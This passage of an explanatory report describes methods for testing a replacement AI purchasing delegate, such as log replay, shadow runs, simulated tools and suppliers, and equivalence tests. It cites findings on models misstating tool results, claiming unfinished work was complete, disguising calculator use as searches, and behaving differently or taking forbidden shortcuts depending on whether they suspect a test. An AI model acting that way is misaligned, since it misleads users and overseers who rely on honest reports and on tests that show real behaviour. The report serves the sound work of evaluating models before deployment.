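They compared replay with two other ways of forecasting. The first, their primary comparison, assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been under the previous model. The second used hard prompts, chosen because earlier models had responded badly to them. OpenAI had hard prompts for only nine of the 20 behaviours, all of them kinds of disallowed content such as hate speech. Across three changes of model, these nine gave 27 cases, and in 13 of them the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13, while the hard prompts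 did so in 7, about as many as guessing would. However, a deployer can't know beforehand which rates will change that much. Over all 27 cases, replay was right 20 times and the hard prompts 16.

Across all 20 behaviours and all three changes of model, forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 is perfect. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times more common than others in every model. For GPT-5.4, the published forecasts give a correlation of about 0.88, while assuming GPT-5.2's rates would stay the same gives about 0.87.

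The replay also picked up a new kind of misbehaviour, which the researchers call calculator hacking. GPT-5.1 had begun using its web browser as a calculator while presenting this to users as a search. The researchers' automated review of the replayed conversations would have found this before release. The behaviour was fairly common, so finding it is only modest evidence that the method would find other new kinds of misbehaviour.

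### Where the forecasts failed

For GPT-5.4, replay did no better overall than assuming nothing would change. Its forecasts were closer to the real rate on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse.

| Behaviour (per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
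| Claiming unfinished work was complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay predicted the threefold rise in false reports about tools almost exactly, but it also predicted that invented facts would halve, and they increased. Calculator hacking was 21 times more common than replay predicted, while assuming the old model's rate would have been off by a factor of three. Replay was more accurate than the old rate for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine that changed less. It seems worth doing when the two models behave differently, but seems to add mostly its own errors when they behave alike.

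The evidence on GPT-5.4 is also slightly weaker than a forecast filed before release would be. Williams and colleagues registered predictions on 6 March 2026, before the release, but replaced them on 20 April after improving the method and before looking at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected two mistakes in the figures they were comparing against. In the corrected analysis, replay estimated rates better than the hard prompts did (p = 0.047), but they do not treat this as a confirmed result. With the March predictions, the same comparison gave p = 0.13.

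The researchers traced the errors by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Both the model and the conversations were right, so any gap between that result and GPT-5.4's real behaviour had to come from the testing environment. To isolate the effect of outdated conversations, they then compared GPT-5.4's replies to its own users' conversations with its replies to GPT-5.2's users. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the test replies and the software that serves users, which they have since fixed.

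Before testing the new model, the purchasing company should run the same check by replaying the old model in the same set-up and comparing its choices with the log. If the old model accepts far more offers than it did in reality, something in the set-up is wrong, perhaps a missing attachment or a tool that returns an error. This check also has to happen before the retirement date.

Conversations also go out of date. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models, although changes to OpenAI's system prompt may explain some of that variation. They suggest replaying the most recent conversations. For a buyer, last month's negotiations are probably a better guide than last year's, unless the work is seasonal.

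### Public data and rare failures

A company that has only just started using a delegate has no log to replay, but it might use someone else's. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts were still right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time.

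The public data did much worse on behaviour that resembles a delegate's. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) singles out six kinds of misbehaviour tied to using tools and carrying out tasks, and the errors on these were about 37 times larger than on the rest. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations in the study had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. A purchasing delegate's work is very different, so a new deployer would probably learn more from 50 of its own past contracts, even ones that people negotiated.

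Any random sample is likely to miss failures that are rare enough. OpenAI estimates that its own method can detect failures down to about one in 200,000 messages. The purchasing company can detect only much more common ones. A failure that occurs once in 200 decisions has about a 5% chance of not appearing in a replay of 600. Failures on exclusivity clauses are even harder to detect, because only contracts that contain such a clause can reveal them. If the log has nine, a model that wrongly accepts 28% of such clauses would still have about a 5% chance of refusing all nine. Running the new model a hundred times on each clause would measure its randomness well but would still test only nine wordings. The company needs to write new clauses, including some that avoid the word "exclusive".

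### Does the new model recognise a replay as a test?

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently, and then the replay doesn't show how it would behave in real use. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read finished conversations and classify each as real use or a test. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of conversations from conventional evaluations. The conventional ones were often recognizable by their format, such as an exam-style question.

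This is encouraging for replay, but GPT-5.2 is now an old model, and the comparison used ordinary chats. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's audits judged awareness of being tested to have shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. A careless replay also gives the model clues that it is being tested. If the supplier's email dates from March and the delegate's calendar tool returns a date in December, a capable model may well notice, so the tester should restore the original date along with everything else.

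A model that suspects it is being tested does not always behave differently, and the evidence on when it does is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose, whether accurately or not, changed the results a great deal. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which it calls very tentative, that added one line to a task telling Claude Fable 5.2 that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The model then took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate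 fell from 57% to 53%. The line may have mattered because it hinted at the benchmark's purpose, which would fit Hsu and Arnesen's result.

The purchasing company has a problem if the new model is more likely than the old one to suspect that it is being tested. Replaying past decisions with both models under identical conditions would not correct for this, because only the new model would behave better than it does in real use.

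## What does shadow running add when the delegate acts over many steps?

A replay has to stop as soon as the new model acts differently from the old one, because the supplier's recorded replies were to the old model's offers. This is a serious limit for the purchasing delegate, since most of its work comes in sequences where the reply to each offer shapes the next decision.

Small differences between the models add up over many steps. Suppose the new model makes the same choice as the old one 95% of the time at each step, independently of the other steps. It would follow the recorded path through a ten-step negotiation only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). So a model that scores 95% when replayed on separate decisions could still take a different course in about four out of ten negotiations of that length.

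### How fast a recorded run goes out of date

Gonuguntla (2026) measured this in *The Replay Gap*, using agents that fix software bugs. The study is about programs that switch an agent between cheaper and more expensive models partway through a task, which is close to what happens when a delegate's model changes during an engagement. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real bugs, and each agent had 50 steps to type commands and submit a repair. The two models were versions of Qwen3 with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

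Gonuguntla let one model work through a task to the end, then went back to the points 30% and 70% of the way through. At each point, the software rebuilt the agent's working environment by re-running the recorded commands, and the other model continued from there with access to the full record. As a control, the original model also continued from the same point. The rebuilt environments were nearly exact, since only one of 11,702 re-run commands returned a different success or error code. The experiment produced 717 continuations to compare with the original runs.

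| Change of model | Fork point | Difference from original run: same model | Difference: other model | Steps still valid: same model | Steps still valid: other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small to large | 30% | 0.67 | 0.94 | 27% | 3% |
| Small to large | 70% | 0.49 | 0.75 | 63% | 34% |
| Large to small | 30% | 0.23 | 0.90 | 74% | 8% |
| Large to small | 70% | 0.16 | 0.61 | 86% | 39% |

The difference runs from 0 (identical commands) to 1 (nothing in common). A recorded step is valid if the continuation had not departed from the original run before that step. After an early swap, only 3% to 8% of the remaining record was valid, so a tester scoring the new model against it would have been judging the model almost entirely in situations it would never have reached.

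Most early swaps diverged immediately. The new model's first command differed from the recorded one in 74% of swaps from small to large and 77% of swaps from large to small, compared with 35% and 6% in the controls. The swaps from large to small give cleaner evidence because the small model was a noisy control. Even with randomness turned off, it departed from its own earlier run more than 90% of the time, which Gonuguntla attributes to the way the software served it.

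Later swaps changed less, probably because most of the work was already done when the new model took over. Similarly, a new model can change less in a negotiation that lacks only a delivery date than in one that has just opened. The comparison also counted two commands as different if they differed by a single character, even when they did the same thing. A purchasing delegate that mostly accepts, counters, declines or asks would probably diverge more slowly than these agents did.

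### Did the different path lead to a different result?

Swapping models usually did not change the outcome, because nearly every run failed. The models solved between 0% and 3% of the tasks on their own. Five swaps changed the outcome, and none of the 359 controls did. In three of the five, the large model took over and solved a task that the small one had failed. In the other two, the small model took over and failed a task that the large one had solved.

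Those five changes involved only three tasks, because two of them changed result at both fork points. If swaps and controls were equally likely to change a result, the changes in all three tasks would come from swaps one time in eight. This pattern is expected from the divergence figures, but on its own it is weak evidence.

Gonuguntla also tested whether logs could predict the results of the swaps. The prediction for each swap was the result the incoming model had achieved when it did the whole task alone. These predictions were right 97% to 100% of the time, but only because nearly every swap failed. In five cases the swap either succeeded or was predicted to succeed, and the prediction was wrong in all five. The three rescues had been predicted to fail, and two swaps predicted to succeed failed. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of the five.

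Gonuguntla's study shows that a tester can't string together replays of single decisions and treat the result as a forecast of a whole negotiation. It doesn't undermine using those replays to test only the next action. Gonuguntla calls the study a pilot, and it used small, compressed models with short inputs on tasks that were mostly too hard for them. It doesn't show that relying on a log would lead a tester to choose the wrong replacement for a competent delegate.

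### Reweighting the log

Statisticians have a method for estimating how one decision-maker would have done from another's records. *Importance sampling* counts each recorded run more or less heavily according to how likely the new model would have been to produce it. If the old model accepts a certain kind of quote half the time and the new one accepts it 80% of the time, a recorded acceptance counts 1.6 times. For a run of T steps the weight is a product:

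w = [π_new(a₁ | h₁) / π_old(a₁ | h₁)] × … × [π_new(a_T | h_T) / π_old(a_T | h_T)]

Here a_t is the action at step t, h_t is everything the delegate had seen by then, and π is the probability each model gives to that action. The supplier's behaviour cancels out because the supplier would respond the same way to the same offer whichever model wrote it. Multiplying each run's result by its weight and averaging over the runs estimates how the new model would have done.

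The method fails on long runs because the ratios multiply. Suppose the old model chooses between two actions at random at every step, while the new model always takes one of them. Each recorded step that matches the new model's choice doubles the run's weight, and any mismatch reduces it to zero. After ten steps, only one run in 1,024 has any weight on average, so a log of 600 such runs would more likely than not have no run with any weight. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) named the problem, and *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proved that the error can double with every added step.

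Free text makes this worse. The old model could word a counter-offer in many ways and would almost never have written the new model's exact email, so most of the new model's actions have practically no counterpart in the log. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) points out that collecting more of the old model's logs does not help with an action the old model never takes.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, tested importance sampling on language-model agents doing simulated shopping, household tasks, science experiments and question answering. Even with the old model's exact probabilities, the importance weights ranged over 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. The plain method tended to reverse the true rankings, with an average correlation of −0.61 with real performance. In a common variant, which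 divides by the sum of the weights, the estimate often depended almost entirely on a single run.

It worked better to train a program on the logs to imitate how the environment responds, then let the new agent act inside that imitation. The resulting rankings of agents correlated with real performance at 0.82 on average. But most of those agents were versions of the same agent with different amounts of random behaviour added, which are easier to tell apart than two good models. The method also needs access to the new model's internals, so it is little use to a company renting its model from a vendor.

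The purchasing company could reduce the problem by reweighting broad actions, such as accepting or declining, and running both models many times on each situation to estimate the probability of each action. That might work for a negotiation with two or three decisions. But it would treat a polite counter-offer and an insulting one as the same action, even though suppliers would react to them differently.

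### How a shadow run works

A shadow run avoids some of these difficulties because it uses live inputs. The simplest kind suits programs that give one answer to each request. *Shadow tests*, written for customers of Amazon's cloud service, AWS, describes how the system copies each live request to the new model, returns only the current model's answer, and can log the new model's answer for comparison. An agent may use several tools before it answers, so the system also has to block external writes and irreversible actions, as the survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) specifies.

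Suppose a carton supplier emails the purchasing delegate. The system gives both models the email and the same correspondence, notes and instructions, and the old model replies as usual. The new model can look up real stock levels and past prices, since reading them changes nothing. When it tries to send an email, accept a quote or pay an invoice, a *stub* (a stand-in for the real tool) records the attempt and returns an invented confirmation. Its edits to the delegate's notes go into a temporary copy.

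The system then throws away that copy and waits for the next real event. At the next step, the new model starts again from the real history, including whatever the old model actually sent. Without this reset, the new model's record would fill up with offers that no supplier received, and within a few emails the two models would be discussing different deals. Because of the reset, the new model always works from the old model's notes, so a shadow run does not test whether it can write notes that it can use later. Goyal and Ray found that most of the damage to memory happened when the notes were written.

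The deployer also has to sort the tools carefully. Requesting a quote through a supplier's website tells the supplier that the company is interested, even though it may seem like only reading data, and a second request a minute later may look odd. The stub should handle the new model's request as well.

A shadow run uses live inputs, so nobody has to rebuild an old price list or restore an old date, and the model has fewer clues that it is being tested. Live work also includes events that testers forget to put in their tests. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026), on agents that schedule factory work, lists temporary maintenance, shift changes and human overrides. It warns against blaming the agent for every mismatch, because the test set-up may have left out a real constraint. If the head of purchasing tells the old delegate to stop buying from a supplier and the message never reaches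 the shadow, the shadow's next order to that supplier is the set-up's fault.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, places shadow running after tests on recorded and simulated data and before a canary rollout. tianpan.co's *The Trace Replay Your New Model Cannot Trust* notes that shadow running doubles the bill for running models, so teams often cut it short. For a purchasing delegate, that bill is small compared with the value of the contracts, and time is scarcer. If the 600 logged decisions took a year, a 60-day notice period would provide about 100 decisions to shadow, and the 14 days that Google gave for Gemini 4 Argon would provide about 23.

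### Counting disagreements and weighing them

The simplest summary of a shadow run is the *disagreement rate*, the probability that the two versions choose a different outcome for the same input. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, write it as

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

where x is a request drawn from the real workload and g is the type of outcome a version chooses, such as answering, abstaining, escalating to a person or authorising an action. For the purchasing delegate the types would be accept, counter, decline and ask. Abbas and colleagues point out that the rate misses any change within a type, so the tester still has to compare the amounts, as in a replay.

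A disagreement rate below the noise floor does not prove that the models behave alike, because a very consistent new model can match the old one more often than the old one matches itself.

The larger weakness is that the rate counts every disagreement equally. Suppose two candidates each shadow 100 decisions. Candidate A disagrees with the old model 12 times, always by haggling over a small order that the old model accepted, which would waste about $50 of staff time each time. Candidate B disagrees twice. It accepts a quote of $19,000 that the old model bargained down to $16,000, and it accepts an exclusivity clause that the old model refused. B's disagreement rate is only 2%, compared with 12% for A, but B's overpayment alone would cost an average of $30 per shadowed decision, compared with about $6 for all of A's disagreements.

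Abbas and colleagues sort failures into two groups. Where a failure has a defensible price, they multiply its probability by its cost and add up the results, as in the $6 and $30 above. Where it does not, they set a maximum probability and reject any system that exceeds it, however much money the system saves elsewhere. Exclusivity clauses belong in the second group because the mandate forbids them, so Candidate B is rejected.

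Abbas and colleagues argue that the operator should not choose the prices and limits alone, because low prices and loose limits make more systems look acceptable. This matters when a deployer runs the delegate for a paying principal, because the deployer saves money by moving to a cheaper model while the principal gets the worse contracts.

### One negotiation as the shadow sees it

Suppose a supplier quotes $18,000 for a year's cartons, and the two models respond as follows.

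| Supplier's message | Old model (sent) | New model (logged only) |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes $18,000 | Offers $16,500 | Offers $14,500 |
| Comes down to $16,900 with monthly delivery | Accepts | Accepts |
| Sends its standard contract | Signs | Signs |

The models agreed on the type of outcome all three times but disagreed once on the amount. On this evidence, the new model looks like a slightly tougher version of the old one.

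But the supplier answered only the old model's offer of $16,500. An offer of $14,500 might have led to a deal at $16,000, or the supplier might have stopped replying. The supplier might also have agreed to $15,000 on condition that the company "shall obtain all its requirements for cartons" from it. A buyer who pushes harder on price is more likely to get such a condition, because exclusivity is one of the few things a supplier can ask for in return. The new model's bargaining could therefore lead to more exclusivity clauses than the old model's did, and the shadow run would not show those extra clauses.

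Even the agreement at the second step is weaker evidence than it seems. The new model was reading a record that already included the delegate's offer of $16,500, and Choi and colleagues found that models tend to continue in the style of the record they inherit. After its own offer of $14,500, the new model might have held out for less than $16,900. tianpan.co notes more generally that the input at turn 7 of a shadowed session reflects what the old model did at turn 6.

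A shadow log also measures the new model's losses better than its gains. If the new model would have accepted a quote that the old one bargained down, the company knows how much the new model would have lost, because the old model got the better deal. If the new model would have kept bargaining where the old one accepted, the gain is unknown, as in a replay. A dollar total from the log will therefore tend to favour a replacement that bargains like the old model over one that bargains harder.

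Two parts of the log avoid most of these problems. One is the opening move in each new negotiation, which the new model makes before the old one has influenced anything except the wider relationship with the supplier. The other is the next move in a negotiation that is still open, because if the company switched models that day, the new model would face the same history the old one had left. For the four open negotiations, the shadow run is therefore a good test of the new model's first step after taking over but a poor test of later steps.

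### Copying the systems the company controls

To test the new model over more than one step, the tester has to let its actions take effect somewhere harmless. The company's own software is the easiest part to reproduce. The company can copy its stock records, budget and supplier files into a *sandbox*, an isolated environment, and let the new model work there for a simulated month without resets. This would catch failures that build up over several actions. For example, a model might split one purchase into two $12,000 contracts to stay under the $20,000 limit. It might never do this in a shadow run, because the reset erases the first contract before the model can place the second.

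The tester can also *fork* the sandbox, which means saving its complete state and continuing from that point in several different ways. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) describes a system that saves the state just before each user reply, then restores it and tries different replies. The purchasing company could give the new model three different answers to its $14,500 offer, one of them containing a disguised exclusivity clause.

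A restored copy may differ from the original without anyone noticing. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) reports that restoring an environment now takes few resources, and recommends that researchers measure and report how faithful the copy is. They can do this by running the same fixed, simple program in both and checking how often the results match. Gonuguntla's comparison of return codes was a check of this kind. A supplier can't be copied this way, so its replies have to come from another source.

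### Simulated tools

Another language model can imitate the parts of the outside world that respond through software, such as a supplier's price page or a courier's booking system. *Firefly* (2026) describes a simulator that starts from recorded tool calls. If the agent's call means the same as a recorded one, the simulator returns the recorded answer. If the call differs in a small detail, a language model adapts the recorded answer. If the call resembles nothing on record, the agent gets an error. In tests, 78.9% of the answers that reached the agent were exact copies of real ones. This design is safe, but a new model is likely to try calls unlike any on record, which will return errors.

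Simulators that invent answers more freely can also make successful runs harder to recognise. *Gecko* (2026) tested whether a language model could judge from an agent's run if the task had succeeded. The judge recognised 96.7% of successful runs when the tools were real and 91.3% when they were simulated. It recognised 87.5% of failures in both cases.

The largest trial is OpenAI's. In the same work that forecast ChatGPT's misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues simulated tools for about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could have caused the very harm they wanted to forecast, so another model, GPT-5.4, supplied the tools' responses. They gave it four aids:

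- the original session, so that an identical call could get an identical answer and earlier network failures could recur
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands that needed no outside connection
- a searchable database of tool calls and answers from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

In a test of realism, GPT-5.4 saw the start of a session with two continuations, one real and one simulated, and was asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all four. A perfect imitation would be picked 50% of the time.

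This is impressive for sessions that can involve hundreds of tool calls, but the test measures only whether a continuation looks real, and one with a made-up price can still look real. Williams and colleagues also tuned the simulator over eight rounds against this kind of judge, and a stronger judge might have found differences that GPT-5.4 missed. They used only sessions for which they had the complete code, and they note that the original session helps less when the new model takes a very different path. They published forecasts of GPT-5.5's misbehaviour in this setting, but no figures for its behaviour after release.

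Another of their findings suggests that many steps may matter less than Gonuguntla's results imply. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns of a conversation did not noticeably improve their forecasts over simulating one. But they were forecasting how often a single reply contains misbehaviour, and the price of a carton contract depends on the whole exchange.

### Simulated suppliers

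A language model can also play the supplier. Researchers have mostly studied this with customers, and they found that simulated customers can make an agent look more successful than it is with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

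The simulated customers were too easy to deal with. People wrote short messages 29.0% of the time, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o playing a customer. GPT-4o was also polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. The simulated customers gave all their details at once and rarely complained when the agent made a mistake. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. In a small trial, a prompt written to fix these faults reduced some of them but lowered the overall realism score from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

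*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. Simulated users made the agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better than it was on moderately difficult ones.

Suppliers and customers want different things, so these figures may not carry over. But an overly agreeable simulated supplier would distort the purchasing company's comparison. It would give in to a $14,500 offer that a real supplier would ignore, making the new model's tougher bargaining look better than it is.

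One advantage of simulated suppliers over real ones is that the tester sets the lowest price they will accept. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) uses this kind of control to score agents against a perfectly rational bargainer on how often they reach a deal, how many rounds they take and how much of the possible joint gain they achieve. The purchasing company would also want to know its own share of that gain.

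Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare agents on many tasks, then repeating a smaller set with people in place of the simulators to see whether the ranking holds. Finding people to negotiate with the agents is not hard. *PieArena* (2026) collected 89 negotiations between students and agents in one class exercise, and another 55 from a take-home assignment about a job offer. The company's own buyers, who know how real suppliers behave, could spend an afternoon playing that role.

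The company can also use the log to check its simulated supplier. It gives the simulator a real negotiation up to and including one of the old model's offers, then compares the simulated reply with what the real supplier wrote. This checks the simulator only on the kinds of offer that the old model made. To check it on an opening bid of $14,500 against an $18,000 quote, the company would have to search its files from before it had a delegate for a human buyer who bargained that hard.

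## How close must the two models' behaviour be, and how is that tested?

Replays and shadow runs show the purchasing company cases where the two models chose differently. There will almost always be some, since even the old model can choose differently when given the same case twice. The company therefore has to decide how much difference it can accept, then show that the real difference is smaller.

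### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "the same"

Two models should not be treated as the same just because a test finds no significant difference between them. Kang and colleagues did roughly this when they took the 0.7-point gap in compliance between GLM and DeepSeek as a sign that the swap preserved the agent's behaviour. The 95% interval around that gap runs from −1.8 to +3.5 points. A company that can accept a difference of 4 points may therefore treat the two models as equivalent, but one that can accept only 2 points may not, because the data do not rule out a difference of 3.5.

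With a margin of 2 points, the experiment could not have shown that a model was equivalent to itself. When Kang and colleagues reloaded the identical agent in a new session, the interval ran from −3.4 to +2.3 for GLM, from −2.5 to +0.8 for Gemma and from −2.9 to +3.1 for DeepSeek. A tester can check for this problem by first comparing the old model with itself. If that comparison fails, the test has too few cases to judge a replacement.

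The shortcut also makes weak tests easier to pass, because comparing a dozen decisions will rarely show a significant difference between any two models. Drug regulators faced this problem when makers of generic medicines had to show that a copy delivered as much of the drug to the bloodstream as the original. *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987) describes the standard method at the time, in which the analyst tested for a difference and, if none was significant, checked that the study had an estimated 80% chance of detecting a difference large enough to matter.

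Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), showed that this method can pass an imprecise study and fail a more precise one that measures the same difference. In one example, any difference under 20 units counts as equivalent. A study that measures a difference of 10 passes if its standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the estimate) is 6, but fails if its standard error is 2, because it is then precise enough to show that the difference is not zero. Laboratories that replace a manual test with an automated one can make the same mistake, and *Statistical method for the determination of equivalence of automated test procedures* recommends Schuirmann's alternative partly because it does not favour noisy data.

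### Equivalence and non-inferiority

Schuirmann's alternative starts from the opposite assumption, that the two products differ by too much, and requires the data to disprove it. The tester first fixes an *equivalence margin*, Δ, which is the largest difference that will still count as "the same". If d is the true difference (the new model's result minus the old one's), the models are equivalent when

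−Δ < d < Δ

The *two one-sided tests procedure* uses one test to check whether the data rule out a d of −Δ or lower, and another to check whether they rule out a d of Δ or higher. The tester declares equivalence only if the data rule out both. With each test at the 5% level, this gives the same answer as checking whether the whole 90% interval for d lies between −Δ and Δ. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) asks for a 95% interval instead, which lowers the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence from 5% to 2.5%.

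A *non-inferiority* test checks only that the new treatment is not worse than the old one by more than the margin, Δ. Under EMA's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), the whole confidence interval must lie above −Δ, but there is no upper limit, so the new treatment may be much better than the old one.

Two models can have a statistically significant difference in scores and still be equivalent. *NOLLI (2026)* compared language models' scores on English and Korean versions of the same kinds of puzzle, using an equivalence margin of 10 points. Four models had statistically significant gaps between the two languages, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points, and all four passed the equivalence test.

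A non-inferiority test suits anything where more is plainly better, such as how good a price the delegate gets. An equivalence test suits behaviour where too much and too little are both problems, such as how often the delegate consults the head of purchasing. If the old delegate consults the head on about 10% of its decisions, a new model that does so on about 4% removes oversight the head may be counting on, and one that does so on about 25% wastes the head's time.

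The two models should also concede in equivalent ways, at least in the four open negotiations. If the old model opens 8% below a supplier's quote and the new one opens 20% below, the new one may well get better prices on fresh contracts, but a supplier halfway through a deal would find the buyer suddenly much tougher. The models' appetite for risk should be equivalent too, such as how readily they try an unknown supplier to save money.

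These tests usually compare averages, which can match even when the behaviour differs. *Assessing individual equivalence in parallel group and crossover designs* warns that equal average effects do not guarantee equal variability. A model that opened at the full quote half the time and 16% below it the other half would also average 8% below the quote. The company should therefore also test the spread, for example the share of opening offers more than 12% below the quote.

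### Choosing the margin

Schuirmann says medical experts, not the statistician, should set the margin. For a delegate, the principal should set it, because the principal bears the loss. The head of purchasing may find "2 points" hard to interpret but can judge its practical effect. On 600 decisions a year, 2 percentage points is a net 12 worse decisions. If each costs $1,500 on average, the company is accepting a possible loss of $18,000 a year.

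EMA warns against several ways of choosing a margin that also apply to models:

- **Picking a margin because the test can meet it.** If no trial of a feasible size can rule out an important difference, EMA wants the applicant to admit that instead of widening the margin.
- **Widening the margin because of other expected benefits.** A deployer who expects the new model to be cheaper should show the saving separately and let the principal weigh it.
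- **Choosing the margin after seeing the results.** A company that reads its replay scores first can nearly always find a margin that the new model passes.

*PRISM (2026)*, a study of methods for steering tool-using models, properly handles a margin chosen after the main results were in. A reviewer suggested a margin of 7 points, and all five intervals fell within it. The paper labels this result exploratory and notes that nobody had established that a 7-point difference was negligible.

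EMA's guideline also shows how to tie the margin to the benefit the principal already gets. If past trials show that the old drug beats a placebo by at least 10 units, a margin of 4 keeps at least 60% of that benefit. If the company knows that its delegate saves at least 5% off the quoted price, a margin of 2 percentage points would keep at least 60% of that saving. EMA adds that this calculation is not enough by itself, since a large benefit doesn't make a large loss acceptable.

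Small losses can also add up over several replacements. If each new model is allowed to be up to 2 points worse than the last, the delegate could be 6 points worse after three changes without failing a test. The company can guard against this by also comparing each new model's decisions with those it has on file from the first model.

### Working through the 600 decisions

Suppose the new model replays the 600 logged decisions and chooses differently in 30. The judge prefers the new model's choice in 18 cases and the old one's in 12. The gain is (18 − 12) / 600, or 1.0 percentage point.

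The uncertainty comes only from the 30 disagreements, because each case serves as its own comparison. The standard error is

√(30 − 6²/600) / 600 ≈ 0.91 points

The one-sided 95% lower bound is 1.0 − 1.645 × 0.91, or about −0.5 points. The data therefore rule out the new model being worse by 2 points, so it passes a non-inferiority test at that margin. It fails an equivalence test at the same margin because the upper bound is +2.5 points, which means the new model may be more than 2 points better. That is no reason to reject it on decision quality.

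The result is less secure than it looks. If the judge had rated five of the 18 improvements as worse instead, there would be 13 improvements and 17 worse decisions, and the lower bound would be about −2.2, which fails the test. The sample of 600 cases is also slightly too small for this margin. If the two models were actually equally good and disagreed on 5% of decisions, the new one would pass only about 71% of the time. The company would need about 1,070 cases to raise that to 90%.

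Without paired cases, the numbers grow quickly. Suppose the company compared the old model's decisions from the spring with the new model's decisions on different contracts in the autumn, and that each model is right 95% of the time. The number of cases required for each model is

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 / Δ²

Here 1.645 sets the 5% risk of passing a model that is worse by the full margin, and 1.282 sets a 90% chance of passing one that is equally good. For a 3-point margin, n is about 900 for each model, or three years of decisions in total. For a 2-point margin, it is about 2,000 for each. If the models disagree on 5% of cases, a paired replay needs only about 480 cases for the 3-point margin, which is a good reason to give both models the same situations.

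A shadow run is paired too, but a 60-day notice period provides only about 100 decisions. Even if the models disagreed on 5% of them and had equal scores overall, the lower bound on the difference would be about −3.7 points. The shadow run can reveal large problems, but it can't by itself show that the new model is within 2 points of the old one.

### What a clean record proves

Limits such as the ban on exclusivity need a different calculation, because the company hopes to see no breaches at all. If the new model breaches a limit with probability p in each case, independently, it gets through n cases without a breach with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% and solving for p gives

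p ≈ 3 / n

By the statistical *rule of three*, if a replay of a year's 600 cases shows no breaches, the true breach rate could still be as high as about 0.5% at 95% confidence, or three breaches a year. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the company needs about 3,000 cases without a breach, which is five years' worth.

For exclusivity, the sample size counts only contracts with an exclusivity clause, so the company has to write most of the test clauses itself. About 60 tests without a failure put an upper bound of 5% on the failure rate per clause, and about 300 lower it to 1%, but these bounds apply only to clauses like those the company thought to write.

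By the same rule, the company would need thousands of clean cases to trust a model to respect the $20,000 limit on its own, so testing can't replace the software that blocks larger commitments.

### Separate thresholds for limits, judgement and wording

Savings cannot offset a forbidden outcome, so the company needs more than one score. Zhou recommends making each category of risk a separate test objective. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, similarly evaluated correctness, refusals and style when they looked for a model to replace the one in a commercial question-answering system that handles 5.3 million interactions a month.

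The purchasing company could divide its tests as follows. The numbers are examples, and the head of purchasing would have to set the real ones.

| | Hard limits | Judgement calls | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Exclusivity, spending cap | Price, choice of supplier, when to ask | Tone, length, layout |
| Cases | Purpose-written clauses and attempts to split orders | Replayed and shadowed decisions | A small sample of emails |
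| Test | Count breaches | Non-inferiority for quality, equivalence for asking and conceding | A person reads the sample |
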